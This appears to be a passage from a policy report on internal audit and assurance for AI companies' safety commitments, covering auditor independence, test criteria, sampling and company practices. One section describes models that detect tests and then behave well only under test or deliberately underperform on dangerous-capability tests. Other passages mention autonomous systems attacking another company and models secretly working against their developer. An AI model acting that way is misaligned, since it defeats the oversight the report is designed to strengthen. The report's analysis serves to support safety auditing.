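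A twelve-month wait before auditors can review their own earlier work is a reasonable minimum for an AI company, but it doesn't cover every case. A researcher who wrote the biological-weapons tests could move to internal audit and, thirteen months later, audit those tests while the company is still using them. It would be safer to add a rule that nobody audits a test or policy they wrote for as long as it remains in use.

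The problem is urgent for companies that signed the Accord because they agreed to set up in-house teams by 31 December 2026. The quickest way to fill these teams is to transfer people from safety research. The transferred researchers can be useful from the first day by explaining the tests to other auditors or examining areas they never worked in, such as access to model weights. Until their waiting period ends, an outside specialist should judge the tests they helped to design.

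An auditor who hopes to join the research team next year also has a reason to go easy on it now. The company could require auditors to tell the holder as soon as they apply for a job elsewhere in the company, and take them off audits of the team they applied to join.

### Pay in shares

Many AI companies pay senior staff partly in shares. Suppose the person in the assurance role earns $400,000 a year and has $4 million in shares. If their critical report delays a launch and the shares fall by 5%, they lose $200,000, or half a year's salary. That prospect can affect how they word the report even if nobody threatens them.

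The IIA notes that investments can create a conflict of interest and that some arrangements, such as pay linked to the revenue growth of the activity under review, may impair objectivity.

Shares arguably give the holder some reason to prevent a disaster, which would make them worthless, but more reason to avoid delaying a launch. The loss from a delay is nearly certain and arrives within weeks, while a disaster is unlikely in any given year and may come after the holder has sold. Shares can also fall because a problem has become public, which gives the holder a reason to keep it quiet.

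The simplest solution is to pay the holder and the audit staff in cash and defer part of it for a few years to encourage them to stay. If the board dismisses the holder without good cause, the company should still pay the deferred amount, so that no one can use the threat of losing it to pressure the holder. Someone promoted from inside will probably already own shares. The company can buy these back or exchange them for a fixed sum, which is especially helpful if the company is private and its shares are hard to sell.

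Cash pay is expensive, and some good candidates will refuse it when their colleagues' shares might multiply in value. A board that decides it must offer shares should at least cap the amount, avoid tying the award to launches or a stock market listing, and require the person in the role to disclose all holdings, including shares in competitors.

### Whether the holder should be able to block a release

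Supporters of a veto point out that managers can ignore an auditor's findings, as X did when it declined recommendations from its platform's auditor. A veto would force them to respond. Some releases are also irreversible. Schuett notes that a company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a finding that arrives a week later is too late.

The main objection to having the holder approve launches is that they may later have to report that their own approval was a mistake. For example, an audit might find that the testing team skipped a required test before a launch the holder had approved. Banks avoid this by keeping auditors from operating controls. The Basel Committee adds that auditors shouldn't interfere in business decisions, though they can influence them by challenging management.

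If the holder has a veto, managers could also treat any release the holder didn't block as one the holder had approved, and point to that approval if something went wrong. They would then have less reason to check the release carefully themselves.

An outside auditor could review how the holder uses the veto, which would reduce the problem. But the board would still have no independent internal view of release decisions, which are among the most important the company makes.

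Much of the disagreement over a veto is about whether the board will act on a warning in time. If it will, a veto adds little. Otherwise, a veto may be the only way to stop a launch, but a board that ignores warnings is also unlikely to defend a role holder who blocks a launch the chief executive wants.

Most companies do better to let the holder pause a release, by written notice to the board, until the independent directors decide. Schuett describes a similar process without an automatic pause, in which auditors take serious flaws to the board and the board may order staff to repeat an assessment. The grounds for a pause should be things an auditor can establish, such as a breach of the framework or missing evidence. The directors should have a short deadline, perhaps five working days, and record their reasons. If they miss the deadline, the release stays paused.

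This still gives the holder some influence over the timing of releases, so an outside assessor should occasionally review how they use it. But because the directors make the decision, the holder can later examine whether managers gave the directors accurate information without having to judge a decision the holder made.

### A specimen mandate

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is free for any company to adapt, though METR doesn't present it as ideal. Its wording on assurance stays close to Measure 8.1, with blanks for who gives the assurance and who receives it, and it doesn't cover the holder's pay or removal. A larger company could adopt a fuller mandate such as this one:

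> The board appoints [name] as chief audit executive to give its risk committee independent assurance on whether the company follows its safety framework and whether its measures against systemic risk are adequate. The chief audit executive reports to the committee, and to the chief executive on administrative matters only. A majority of the independent directors must approve the chief audit executive's appointment, removal and pay, and pay will not depend on revenue, release dates or the share price. The chief audit executive may question any employee and examine any record, system or model, under security measures the committee has approved. Only the committee may refuse access, and it must give written reasons. The committee will meet the chief audit executive alone every quarter and will approve a budget that covers staff, outside specialists and computing power. Audit staff will not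 run controls or approve releases. They also will not audit any activity they were responsible for in the past twelve months, or any test or policy they wrote that is still in use. If the chief audit executive notifies the committee in writing that a planned release would breach the framework or lacks required evidence, the company will hold the release until the independent directors have decided and recorded their reasons.

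## Planning and carrying out a check of safety commitments

The first job under such a mandate is to list everything the company has promised. Most promises will be in the safety framework, and others in the codes the company has signed, the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models, and blog posts or letters to legislators. Each entry should give the exact wording, the source, the date and the manager responsible for keeping the promise. If nobody is responsible for a promise, the mandate holder should report that as a finding.

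The holder's own staff should compile the list from the original documents, not from the compliance team's list.

### Turning promises into criteria

Few promises on the list will be precise enough to test. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for a reviewer to deal with this. The simplest is to grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily follow the results because they match the published framework, but two reviewers may interpret the same commitment differently.

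Another method turns each commitment into an objective and a set of controls that should achieve it. One objective might be to keep a model's safety case (the company's structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues list five controls for this objective, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of likely threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each as implemented or not.

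A company can also grade its processes on a five-level maturity scale. For example, a company that has promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous is at the lowest level if it makes few or no forecasts. It reaches level three, the usual target, when staff follow a documented process consistently and managers use the results. Homewood and colleagues think such scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, and these scales suit a promise to improve better than one that a company either keeps or breaks.

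Controls are the best basis for most checks, but confirming that a control exists isn't enough. For example, a company could name two people to monitor a safety case, but neither may have opened it since the launch. For each control, the holder of the assurance role should write down what evidence would show that it worked and what result counts as a pass.

Suppose an invented company's framework promises "appropriate testing before release". The holder could turn those four words into six criteria:

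| Criterion | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff completed every test the framework lists | Test logs, compared with the list in force that day | No test is missing or incomplete, unless a named executive approved the exception in writing before release |
| Staff tested the model that customers received | Hashes (digital fingerprints) of the tested and released files | The hashes match, or staff reran every test that later changes could affect |
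| Staff set the danger limits before they saw any scores | Edit history of the limits | The last edit is older than the first test run |
| Decision-makers had the results in time | Time stamp on the test report, and minutes of the release meeting | The report arrived at least two working days before the meeting |
| Testers tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities | Test plans, transcripts, and a rerun by an outside specialist | The specialist gets no dangerous help that the company's testers missed |
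| The company acted on bad results | Scores, safeguards and release dates | Every model over a limit had the promised safeguards before customers could use it |

Of the six criteria, only the one on testers' effort concerns adequacy and needs a specialist. None of them covers whether the danger limits are set at the right level, so the holder needs a separate adequacy review for that.

The manager who owns the framework should confirm the criteria before anyone collects evidence, and the oversight body should settle any disagreement. Otherwise, management can dispute a bad result by arguing that the commitment meant something else.

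### Commitments too vague to test

Some commitments are too vague to check against criteria like these. Homewood and colleagues cite OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in which the company called its risk thresholds "speculative". They also cite Anthropic's framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, a commitment Anthropic could keep without consulting anyone.

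The holder should first ask for the internal procedure that staff follow, since it may be more precise than the published text. If there isn't one, the holder can propose an interpretation of the published text and ask the oversight body to adopt it in writing. The interpretation should match how an outsider would naturally understand the text. For example, few outsiders would consider one afternoon of questions "appropriate testing" for a major new model.

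If nobody will agree on what a commitment means, the holder of the assurance role should report that they could not determine whether the company complied. Recording a pass would reward the company for writing vaguely.

The holder should also record the vague wording as a finding, with a deadline and the name of the person responsible for fixing it. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, a company could promise in its framework that if a model scores within 10% of a danger limit, two outside specialists will review the results before release. The framework's owner, not the holder, should write the new text.

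### Ranking the risks and agreeing the plan

A company may have only two auditors to check a hundred criteria. Gomez and colleagues recommend risk-based auditing, which concentrates on the areas where the most risk remains with existing controls in place.

The auditors start with a register that scores each risk for likelihood and impact. They then trace how each risk could lead to harm and mark the points where a control should interrupt it. For a major cyberattack that uses the company's model, Gomez and colleagues identify five of these points:

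- The tests that should reveal the dangerous ability.
- The classifiers (automatic filters) that should block harmful answers.
- The monitoring that should spot misuse.
- The incident team that should contain it.
- The decision to release the model.

Each of these risks is a candidate for an audit. In the sample register, theft of the model's weights scores 15, while a test that fails to reveal a dangerous ability scores 10. The scores are only illustrative, but the holder of the assurance role could reasonably rank the missed ability higher, because the company relies on its tests to estimate several other risks. If the tests are wrong, its scores for those risks are probably wrong too.

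The sample audit plan in the same paper allows 100 days for auditing the cyber tests, 100 for the classifiers and 80 for incident response. The total of 280 days is more than one full-time auditor can work in a year, and it doesn't include monitoring or the release decision.

Before the oversight body approves the plan, it should see a list of what the plan leaves out, so that directors knowingly accept those gaps. Managers can suggest risks or ask to move an audit to a different week, but they shouldn't be able to remove one.

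### Model, system and governance audits

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine how the model behaves, system-level audits examine the technology and teams around it, and governance-level audits examine how people make decisions about it.

| Level | Example question | How quickly results go out of date | Cost and disruption | What the audit can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
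| Model | Do the biological-weapons tests reveal what the model can do? | Quickly, as users find new ways round safeguards | High: it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release | Whether someone could steal the weights |
| System | Would monitoring catch a user who got round the safeguards? | Moderately quickly | Medium: ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work | How often users get round the safeguards |
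| Governance | Did the right people see the test results before deciding? | Slowly | Low: it mostly needs interviews and documents | Whether the technical controls work |

An audit that covers only governance would miss worthless tests if the release committee met on time, read the test report and recorded its reasons. A company with a new audit team will still be tempted to audit only governance, because it's cheap and disrupts the fewest engineers' work.

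Gomez and colleagues also describe a combined audit that covers all three levels. It costs the most, but the auditors can reuse evidence, and a weakness at one level may show up at another. A small team could start by following one major release from the test logs, through the safeguards customers actually received, to the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

### How often to check

The audit plan needs revising more often than most areas need auditing. Revising it is cheap, since it mainly takes the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates, such as every quarter, the minimum for a frontier AI company. They describe four options for the audits themselves:

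- Annual audits are the norm for high-risk areas in other industries. At an AI company, they suit governance and the more stable systems.
- Audits every three or six months suit models and fast-changing controls, especially after a serious incident. They are rare elsewhere because each one takes weeks of work, including for the teams under audit.
- Ad hoc reviews deal with unexpected events. They take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.
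- Continuous auditing uses software to test controls all the time, for example by comparing hashes at every release. It's expensive to set up, and somebody has to check the software.

The speed of AI progress makes a yearly check of models hard to defend. METR tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings), so when auditors return, the company's newest model might handle tasks ten times as long as the last model they examined could.

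The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons of individual models were less certain. If METR's current estimate of the doubling time were off by 10% either way, yearly growth would still be between about eightfold and thirteenfold.

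The meaning of a tenfold rise in time horizon is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tasks also involve software, so they don't directly measure help with biological weapons. The estimate is a good reason to check models often, but a board can't use it to determine how much more dangerous the models have become.

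Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, which is about the same as the doubling time of 3.6 months. A company that ties its model-level checks to major releases would therefore see about one doubling between checks. A six-week review is too slow for this pace, so the holder of the assurance role also needs a launch check that takes a few days and covers the most important criteria.

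Homewood and colleagues point out that staff may behave better around the date of a review. If the review comes just before a release, they will be most careful when it matters most. But problems can go unnoticed for months if no release is due, so a company should also keep annual audits of governance and systems.

### Getting access to the evidence

Few auditors need to see a company's most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers of access. Generalist auditors would get read-only access to governance documents, policies, and staff and finance records through the company's normal systems. Technical evaluators could also examine model weights, dangerous-capability results, records of attempts to break the safeguards, and detailed evidence from security incidents.

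The technical evaluators work in a clean room, a closed computer environment with no connection to outside networks. They can't copy text, attach a drive, capture the screen or take data out. For something as sensitive as the encryption keys that protect the weights, they may have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters. The company can also limit how many queries they run.

Auditors can sometimes reach a useful conclusion without using the model. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capability levels. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied on documents about the method. This kind of review can show that a method is sound, but not that staff followed it or that the results are correct.

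Auditors have to talk to staff as well as read the logs to find out what staff did. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or have money at stake in a launch. Private interviews, anonymous surveys, and a written statement from management about what staff may tell auditors all help.

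Auditors should ask about particular events as well as general practice. An engineer who would not volunteer that the team skips tests may still answer honestly when asked to show what the team did the night before, say, the March release.

### Sampling release decisions

Suppose the invented company made 50 release decisions last year, including minor updates. Its framework requires someone outside the project to review the test results each time, but in five cases nobody did. The auditors don't know this and pick 10 of the 50 decisions at random.

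There is a 45/50 chance that the first decision they pick is a clean one. If it is, 44 clean decisions remain among 49, so the chance for the second is 44/49. This continues down to 36/41 for the tenth. The chance that all ten are clean is the product of these fractions:

45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.31

The auditors therefore have about a 31% chance of missing all five failures and telling the board they found nothing wrong. With a sample of 25, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

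Sampling is more useful for controls that operate thousands of times a year, such as approvals for access to the model's weights. In a large population, each pick barely changes the odds for the next. If a share *p* of all approvals broke the rules, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditors need a sample so large that a clean result would be unlikely if the rate were 5%:

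(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The auditors need 59 approvals that all followed the rules. To show that the rate of violations is below 1%, they would need 299. If even one of the 59 broke the rules, they can claim only that the rate is below about 7.8%.

A failure rate below 5% may be acceptable for routine approvals if the company catches and corrects the mistakes, but not for decisions to release powerful models, because a single bad decision could do enormous harm. If the company had skipped the review for only one of the 50 releases, a sample of 25 would miss it half the time. Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since staff have most reason to skip steps when a major launch is running late.

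The holder of the assurance role should therefore examine every rare, serious decision and sample only the routine ones. If each of the 50 decisions takes half a day to check, checking them all takes 25 days, a quarter of the time that Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows for one audit of cyber tests. If that takes too long, the auditors can check every release of a new model and sample the minor updates.

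Auditors need a complete list of released models from which to choose a sample. They should take the list from the systems that deliver models to customers, because the release committee's minutes won't include a model that staff released without asking the committee. The auditors should pick the sample themselves and not let the team under audit offer examples.

### Test results from models that recognise tests

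An auditor can confirm that staff ran a test correctly and still not know what the result means, because many models can detect when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test might look safer than it is, either by behaving well only because of the test or by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Models may also behave worse in a test if they detect that their actions have no real consequences.

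*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family, so later models may well do better.

The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model would consider unprompted whether it was being tested, or whether it would change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting differently because of it as separate questions. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the aspect of awareness measured.

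A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially on tests that are easy to recognise. The holder can ask the testing team how recognisable each test is, which Li and colleagues' published tools can help measure. The holder can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use. It is also worth searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it noticed the test, but finding none proves little because models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

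The holder might therefore give the board reasonable assurance that staff ran every biological-weapons test as the framework requires, but only limited assurance, or none, that the scores reflect how the model behaves with customers.

### Grading and reporting findings

Each finding needs a grade so that directors can tell a missing signature from a dangerous release. The holder should agree the scale with the oversight body before the first audit. It could look like this:

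| Grade | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A model over a danger limit reached customers without the promised safeguards | The holder tells the oversight body the same day, and the directors decide whether to withdraw the model |
| High | Nobody outside the project reviewed the test results for a major release | Management fixes the problem before the next major release |
| Medium | The company deletes incident logs before investigators can use them | Management fixes the problem within 90 days |
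| Low | A complete test report has no date | Management fixes the problem before the next audit |

Gomez and colleagues give the example of the deleted logs and rate it medium. A company that had just had a serious incident might reasonably rate it higher.

Homewood and colleagues argue that delaying a company's releases for every breach would give staff the strongest incentive to comply, but could also lead to rushed repairs and resentment of the reviewers. For more ambitious companies, they suggest naming key areas in advance and delaying releases only for breaches in those areas. On the scale above, only critical and high findings would cause a delay.

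A finding should state what the company required, what happened, why it happened and who will fix it. For the invented company, it might read:

> The framework requires a person outside the project to review test results before every release. We examined all 50 releases last year and found that five, including a major new model, had no such review. The release software does not check for a completed review, and project managers told us they skipped the review when they were short of time. We grade this finding as high. The head of engineering will change the software by 31 March so that it blocks any release without a review. We will examine every release in the following three months.

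The full report should state the level of assurance for each conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that no mechanism yet exists to confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence, and calls for clear assurance levels and a traceable audit process. Another auditor should be able to trace any sentence in the report to the evidence behind it.

### What to publish

The oversight body should get the full report, but the public usually can't. Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure after an outside compliance review:

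- Disclosing nothing protects secrets and may make staff more open with reviewers, but gives outsiders no assurance.
- Announcing that a review took place gives them very little. Companies commonly do this with security certificates, and share the audit report itself only under a confidentiality agreement.
- Publishing a summary puts some pressure on the company to fix problems, though readers may suspect that it left out the worst ones.
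- Publishing a detailed report with planned repairs creates the most pressure, and carries the most risk to security and reputation.

A company can also give different readers different versions of the findings. For a first review, Homewood and colleagues think a company could manage either a minimal or a more ambitious approach. In the minimal approach, the reviewer reads only governance documents and grades the framework as written, and the company announces that the review happened. This wouldn't show whether staff follow the framework. The more ambitious approach adds internal procedures, staff interviews and a simple set of controls. The company then publishes the overall result and gives governments and large customers a private summary.

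The reviewer should write the summary, because managers who write it can choose which findings to include. The company still needs to be able to remove real secrets, but the contract should let the reviewer disclose that the company has removed material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

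Outsiders still couldn't check most of METR's reasoning, but they knew how much they were taking on trust. A holder who publishes a summary of an internal audit could ask for the same right.

### Tracking repairs

The holder should keep a register of open findings that lists, for each one, the owner, the due date and the evidence that will show the repair has worked. Owners can report that they've finished, but only the holder should close a finding.

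A new policy document is rarely enough evidence. At the invented company, the auditors could attempt a dummy release without a review and confirm that the software blocks it. They would then check the next three months of real releases, since engineers may have found a way around the block.

Repairs also have to address the cause. If an outside specialist gets dangerous biological advice from a model by spreading a request over twenty messages, the team could block that exact conversation within an hour, so the specialist should then try other conversations of the same kind. Gomez and colleagues similarly advise auditors to check that repairs fix root causes, not just specific prompts.

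At each meeting, the oversight body should see every overdue finding rated critical or high, and how many times its deadline has been extended. Otherwise, directors could approve a fourth short extension without noticing that the repair is a year late.

### When management disputes or ignores a finding

Managers should see a draft of each finding so they can correct mistakes. The holder should give them a short deadline, such as five working days, and keep every draft so that the oversight body can see what changed.

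If a manager disputes a fact, the holder should ask for evidence. If the log of a supposedly missing test turns up on another server, for example, the holder withdraws the finding and perhaps records poor filing instead. A colleague's recollection that somebody probably ran the test isn't enough to withdraw the finding.

Disputes about how much a breach matters are harder to settle. For example, the head of research might argue that skipping a biological-weapons test was harmless because the previous version of the model had passed it. If the framework requires the test for every released version, the company still broke its promise. The argument might justify a lower grade, but only if the holder finds it convincing. If the holder and the manager still disagree, the report should include the manager's reply next to the finding, and the directors should decide what to do.

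Management may also accept a finding but refuse to fix the problem. The executive responsible for the risk should then sign a statement that gives the reasons, any temporary safeguards and a date for reconsidering the decision. Under the IIA's standards, a chief audit executive who thinks the company is taking too much risk and can't resolve this with senior managers must take the matter to the board, but isn't responsible for resolving the risk.

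Managers who simply don't reply are more difficult, because they have made no decision that anyone can challenge. The oversight body should agree in advance what happens when a repair is overdue:

1. The holder writes to the owner the next day and asks for an explanation and a new date.
2. After ten working days without a satisfactory answer, the holder writes to the chief executive and copies in the chair of the oversight body.
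3. After thirty days, the finding goes on the agenda of the next meeting, and the responsible executive has to explain the delay in person.

A critical finding, or one that affects a release due within weeks, should go straight to the independent directors. If the mandate includes a right to pause releases, this is when to use it.

The directors may hear the evidence and side with management. The holder should normally accept that, record the decision and keep the finding on the register. The holder can raise the finding again if the facts change, for example if the company trains a much more capable model or a competitor has an incident with the same cause. But the holder shouldn't agree to remove the finding from the report, and shouldn't stay silent if the company publicly claims to have kept the commitment.

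If the directors refuse to hear the finding, or allow a public statement they know to be false, the holder has no one left inside the company to appeal to. They should get advice from a lawyer who doesn't work for the company, particularly on confidentiality and whistleblower protection, and consider going to the regulator.

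## What AI companies have in place, inside and outside

Few AI companies have publicly described anyone on the inside who checks that the company keeps its safety commitments. Their published documents mostly cover the people who decide whether to release a model and the people who advise them. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This gives outsiders a closer view than before, but much of the internal checking is still not being done.

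### What the safety frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises did. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

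The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in the study's other three areas, possibly because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. If so, companies could improve fastest in governance.

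The scores below are for seven well-known developers and Nvidia, which signed the Accord.

| Company | Internal audit | Executive risk officer | Board-level risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
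| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit: the last four in the table, plus Cohere, Magic and Naver. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for stating that its framework falls under its wider corporate governance, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the auditors examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff follow procedure.

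Other companies' promises were clearer but narrow. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, committed to internal audits of its compliance with its policy. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Both are compliance reviews, so neither would satisfy the EU Code on its own.

The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies publish, not what they do. A company with good auditors would score badly if its framework was short, and a company with detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite its framework's commitment to share evaluation results. Large technology companies generally have internal auditors, and Amazon's zero means only that its framework gives them no part in checking it.

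The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn credit for hiring an auditor with no relevant expertise. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits" and clear authority to make decisions. The index recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

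For governance and accountability, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. These grades are a poor guide to assurance roles, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. The Future of Life Institute's written recommendations would be more useful to a board that wants to know about audit.

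### Who does what at each company

The table shows whether the people described by each company own the risk, monitor how others manage it, or give independent assurance. Most entries are based on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, so some details may have changed.

| Company | Post or body | Who receives its reports or advice | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the officer's decisions | Owns and monitors |
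| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, and legal and compliance reviewers | Company leadership, which a board committee oversees | Monitors |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Not specified | Unclear |
| Meta | A leadership team | Not specified | Owns |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, a Chief Responsible AI Officer, and internal audit | Not specified | Executives own; auditors may assure |
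| Amazon | The team that tests for critical capabilities | The head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers | Tests, as part of the first line |
| xAI | No clearly defined post | Not specified | Reviews its own adherence |
| Mistral | No published framework | Not specified | Unknown |

At Amazon, the testing team reports any model that crosses a critical threshold to three recipients, including the senior vice-president responsible for building it. This is a sensible way to alert management, but if the senior vice-president decides the result is a false alarm and the testing team disagrees, the framework has no process for taking the disagreement to the board.

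The Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Someone in an assurance role there would have to find out who makes the decision before checking whether they made it properly.

Mistral agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, but Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that hadn't done so. Because Mistral has signed the EU Code, the AI Office may have received an unpublished framework and may know who holds the assurance role there, but the public doesn't.

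### OpenAI's strong committee and missing auditor

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is written for both SB 53 and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure that its risk management functions follow the framework. The directors of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to those directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

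The legal reviewers do second-line work. OpenAI's lawyers also oversee updates to the framework and decide which are needed to keep it "adequate for its purpose", so they aren't well placed to give independent assurance on it.

The document doesn't name anyone who gives the board that assurance. But OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a longer framework under the EU Code, so the version that goes to the AI Office could name someone.

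Release decisions follow a different process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group recommend which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop leadership from overriding the group. Even if leadership lost that power, OpenAI would still need someone else to check the group's work, because the group would be judging safeguards it had recommended.

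OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership and reverse decisions, which is why OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight. But the framework gives the committee no internal auditors, so it depends largely on what leadership tells it. A chief audit executive would fill that gap without changing the committee's powers.

OpenAI employs a "frontier assurances lead", Lama Ahmad. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Ahmad on the access OpenAI is giving to outside evaluators. The quotation suggests that the post involves arranging outside assessments, which is useful but different from carrying out internal ones. A regulator who searched job titles for the word "assurance" could easily mistake the post for an internal assessment role.

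### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the best-documented post of this kind and the hardest to classify. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to appoint one in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and retained the commitment through version 2.2. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, and couldn't tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second.

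It is easier to classify the officer's duties one at a time:

| Duty in version 2.2 | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Approve relevant decisions to train or deploy a model | Owning the risk |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources | Monitoring |
| Receive anonymous reports that the company has broken the policy | Monitoring |
| Read the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards with the chief executive, and share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Owning the risk, and reporting on it |

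The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from the board that can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

None of the four duties is independent assurance, and an officer with the first duty would be checking their own approvals. Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in version 2.2, which allowed reports about the officer's own conduct to go to the board. But if an engineer reported that the team had skipped a test before a launch and didn't mention that the officer had approved it, the report would go to the officer as usual.

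The post is reasonable as a senior manager's job. It gives one person clear responsibility, which most of the other companies lack. But presenting the same person to the AI Office as the holder of the assurance role would be a mistake.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, releasing a substantially different version 3.0 in February 2026. In December, its policy page listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has separate parts on regular Risk Reports, outside review of those reports, and governance. Anyone assessing the officer today should take the duties from the governance part and sort them in the same way. If the officer still approves releases or Risk Reports, someone else has to give assurance on them.

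Anthropic also reviews its Risk Reports internally. When METR examined part of the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR a draft of such a review and five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An internal review that outsiders can read comes close to internal audit. It would count as assurance if the reviewers had no part in writing the report and answered to the board.

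Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of its misalignment assessment. Claude may catch gaps in the argument that tired human readers miss. But the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models might be secretly working against the company, so Claude is hardly an independent reviewer.

### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company. The problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model, which an evaluator can't find out by questioning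 the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. The first task is very close to that of an internal assurance holder. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

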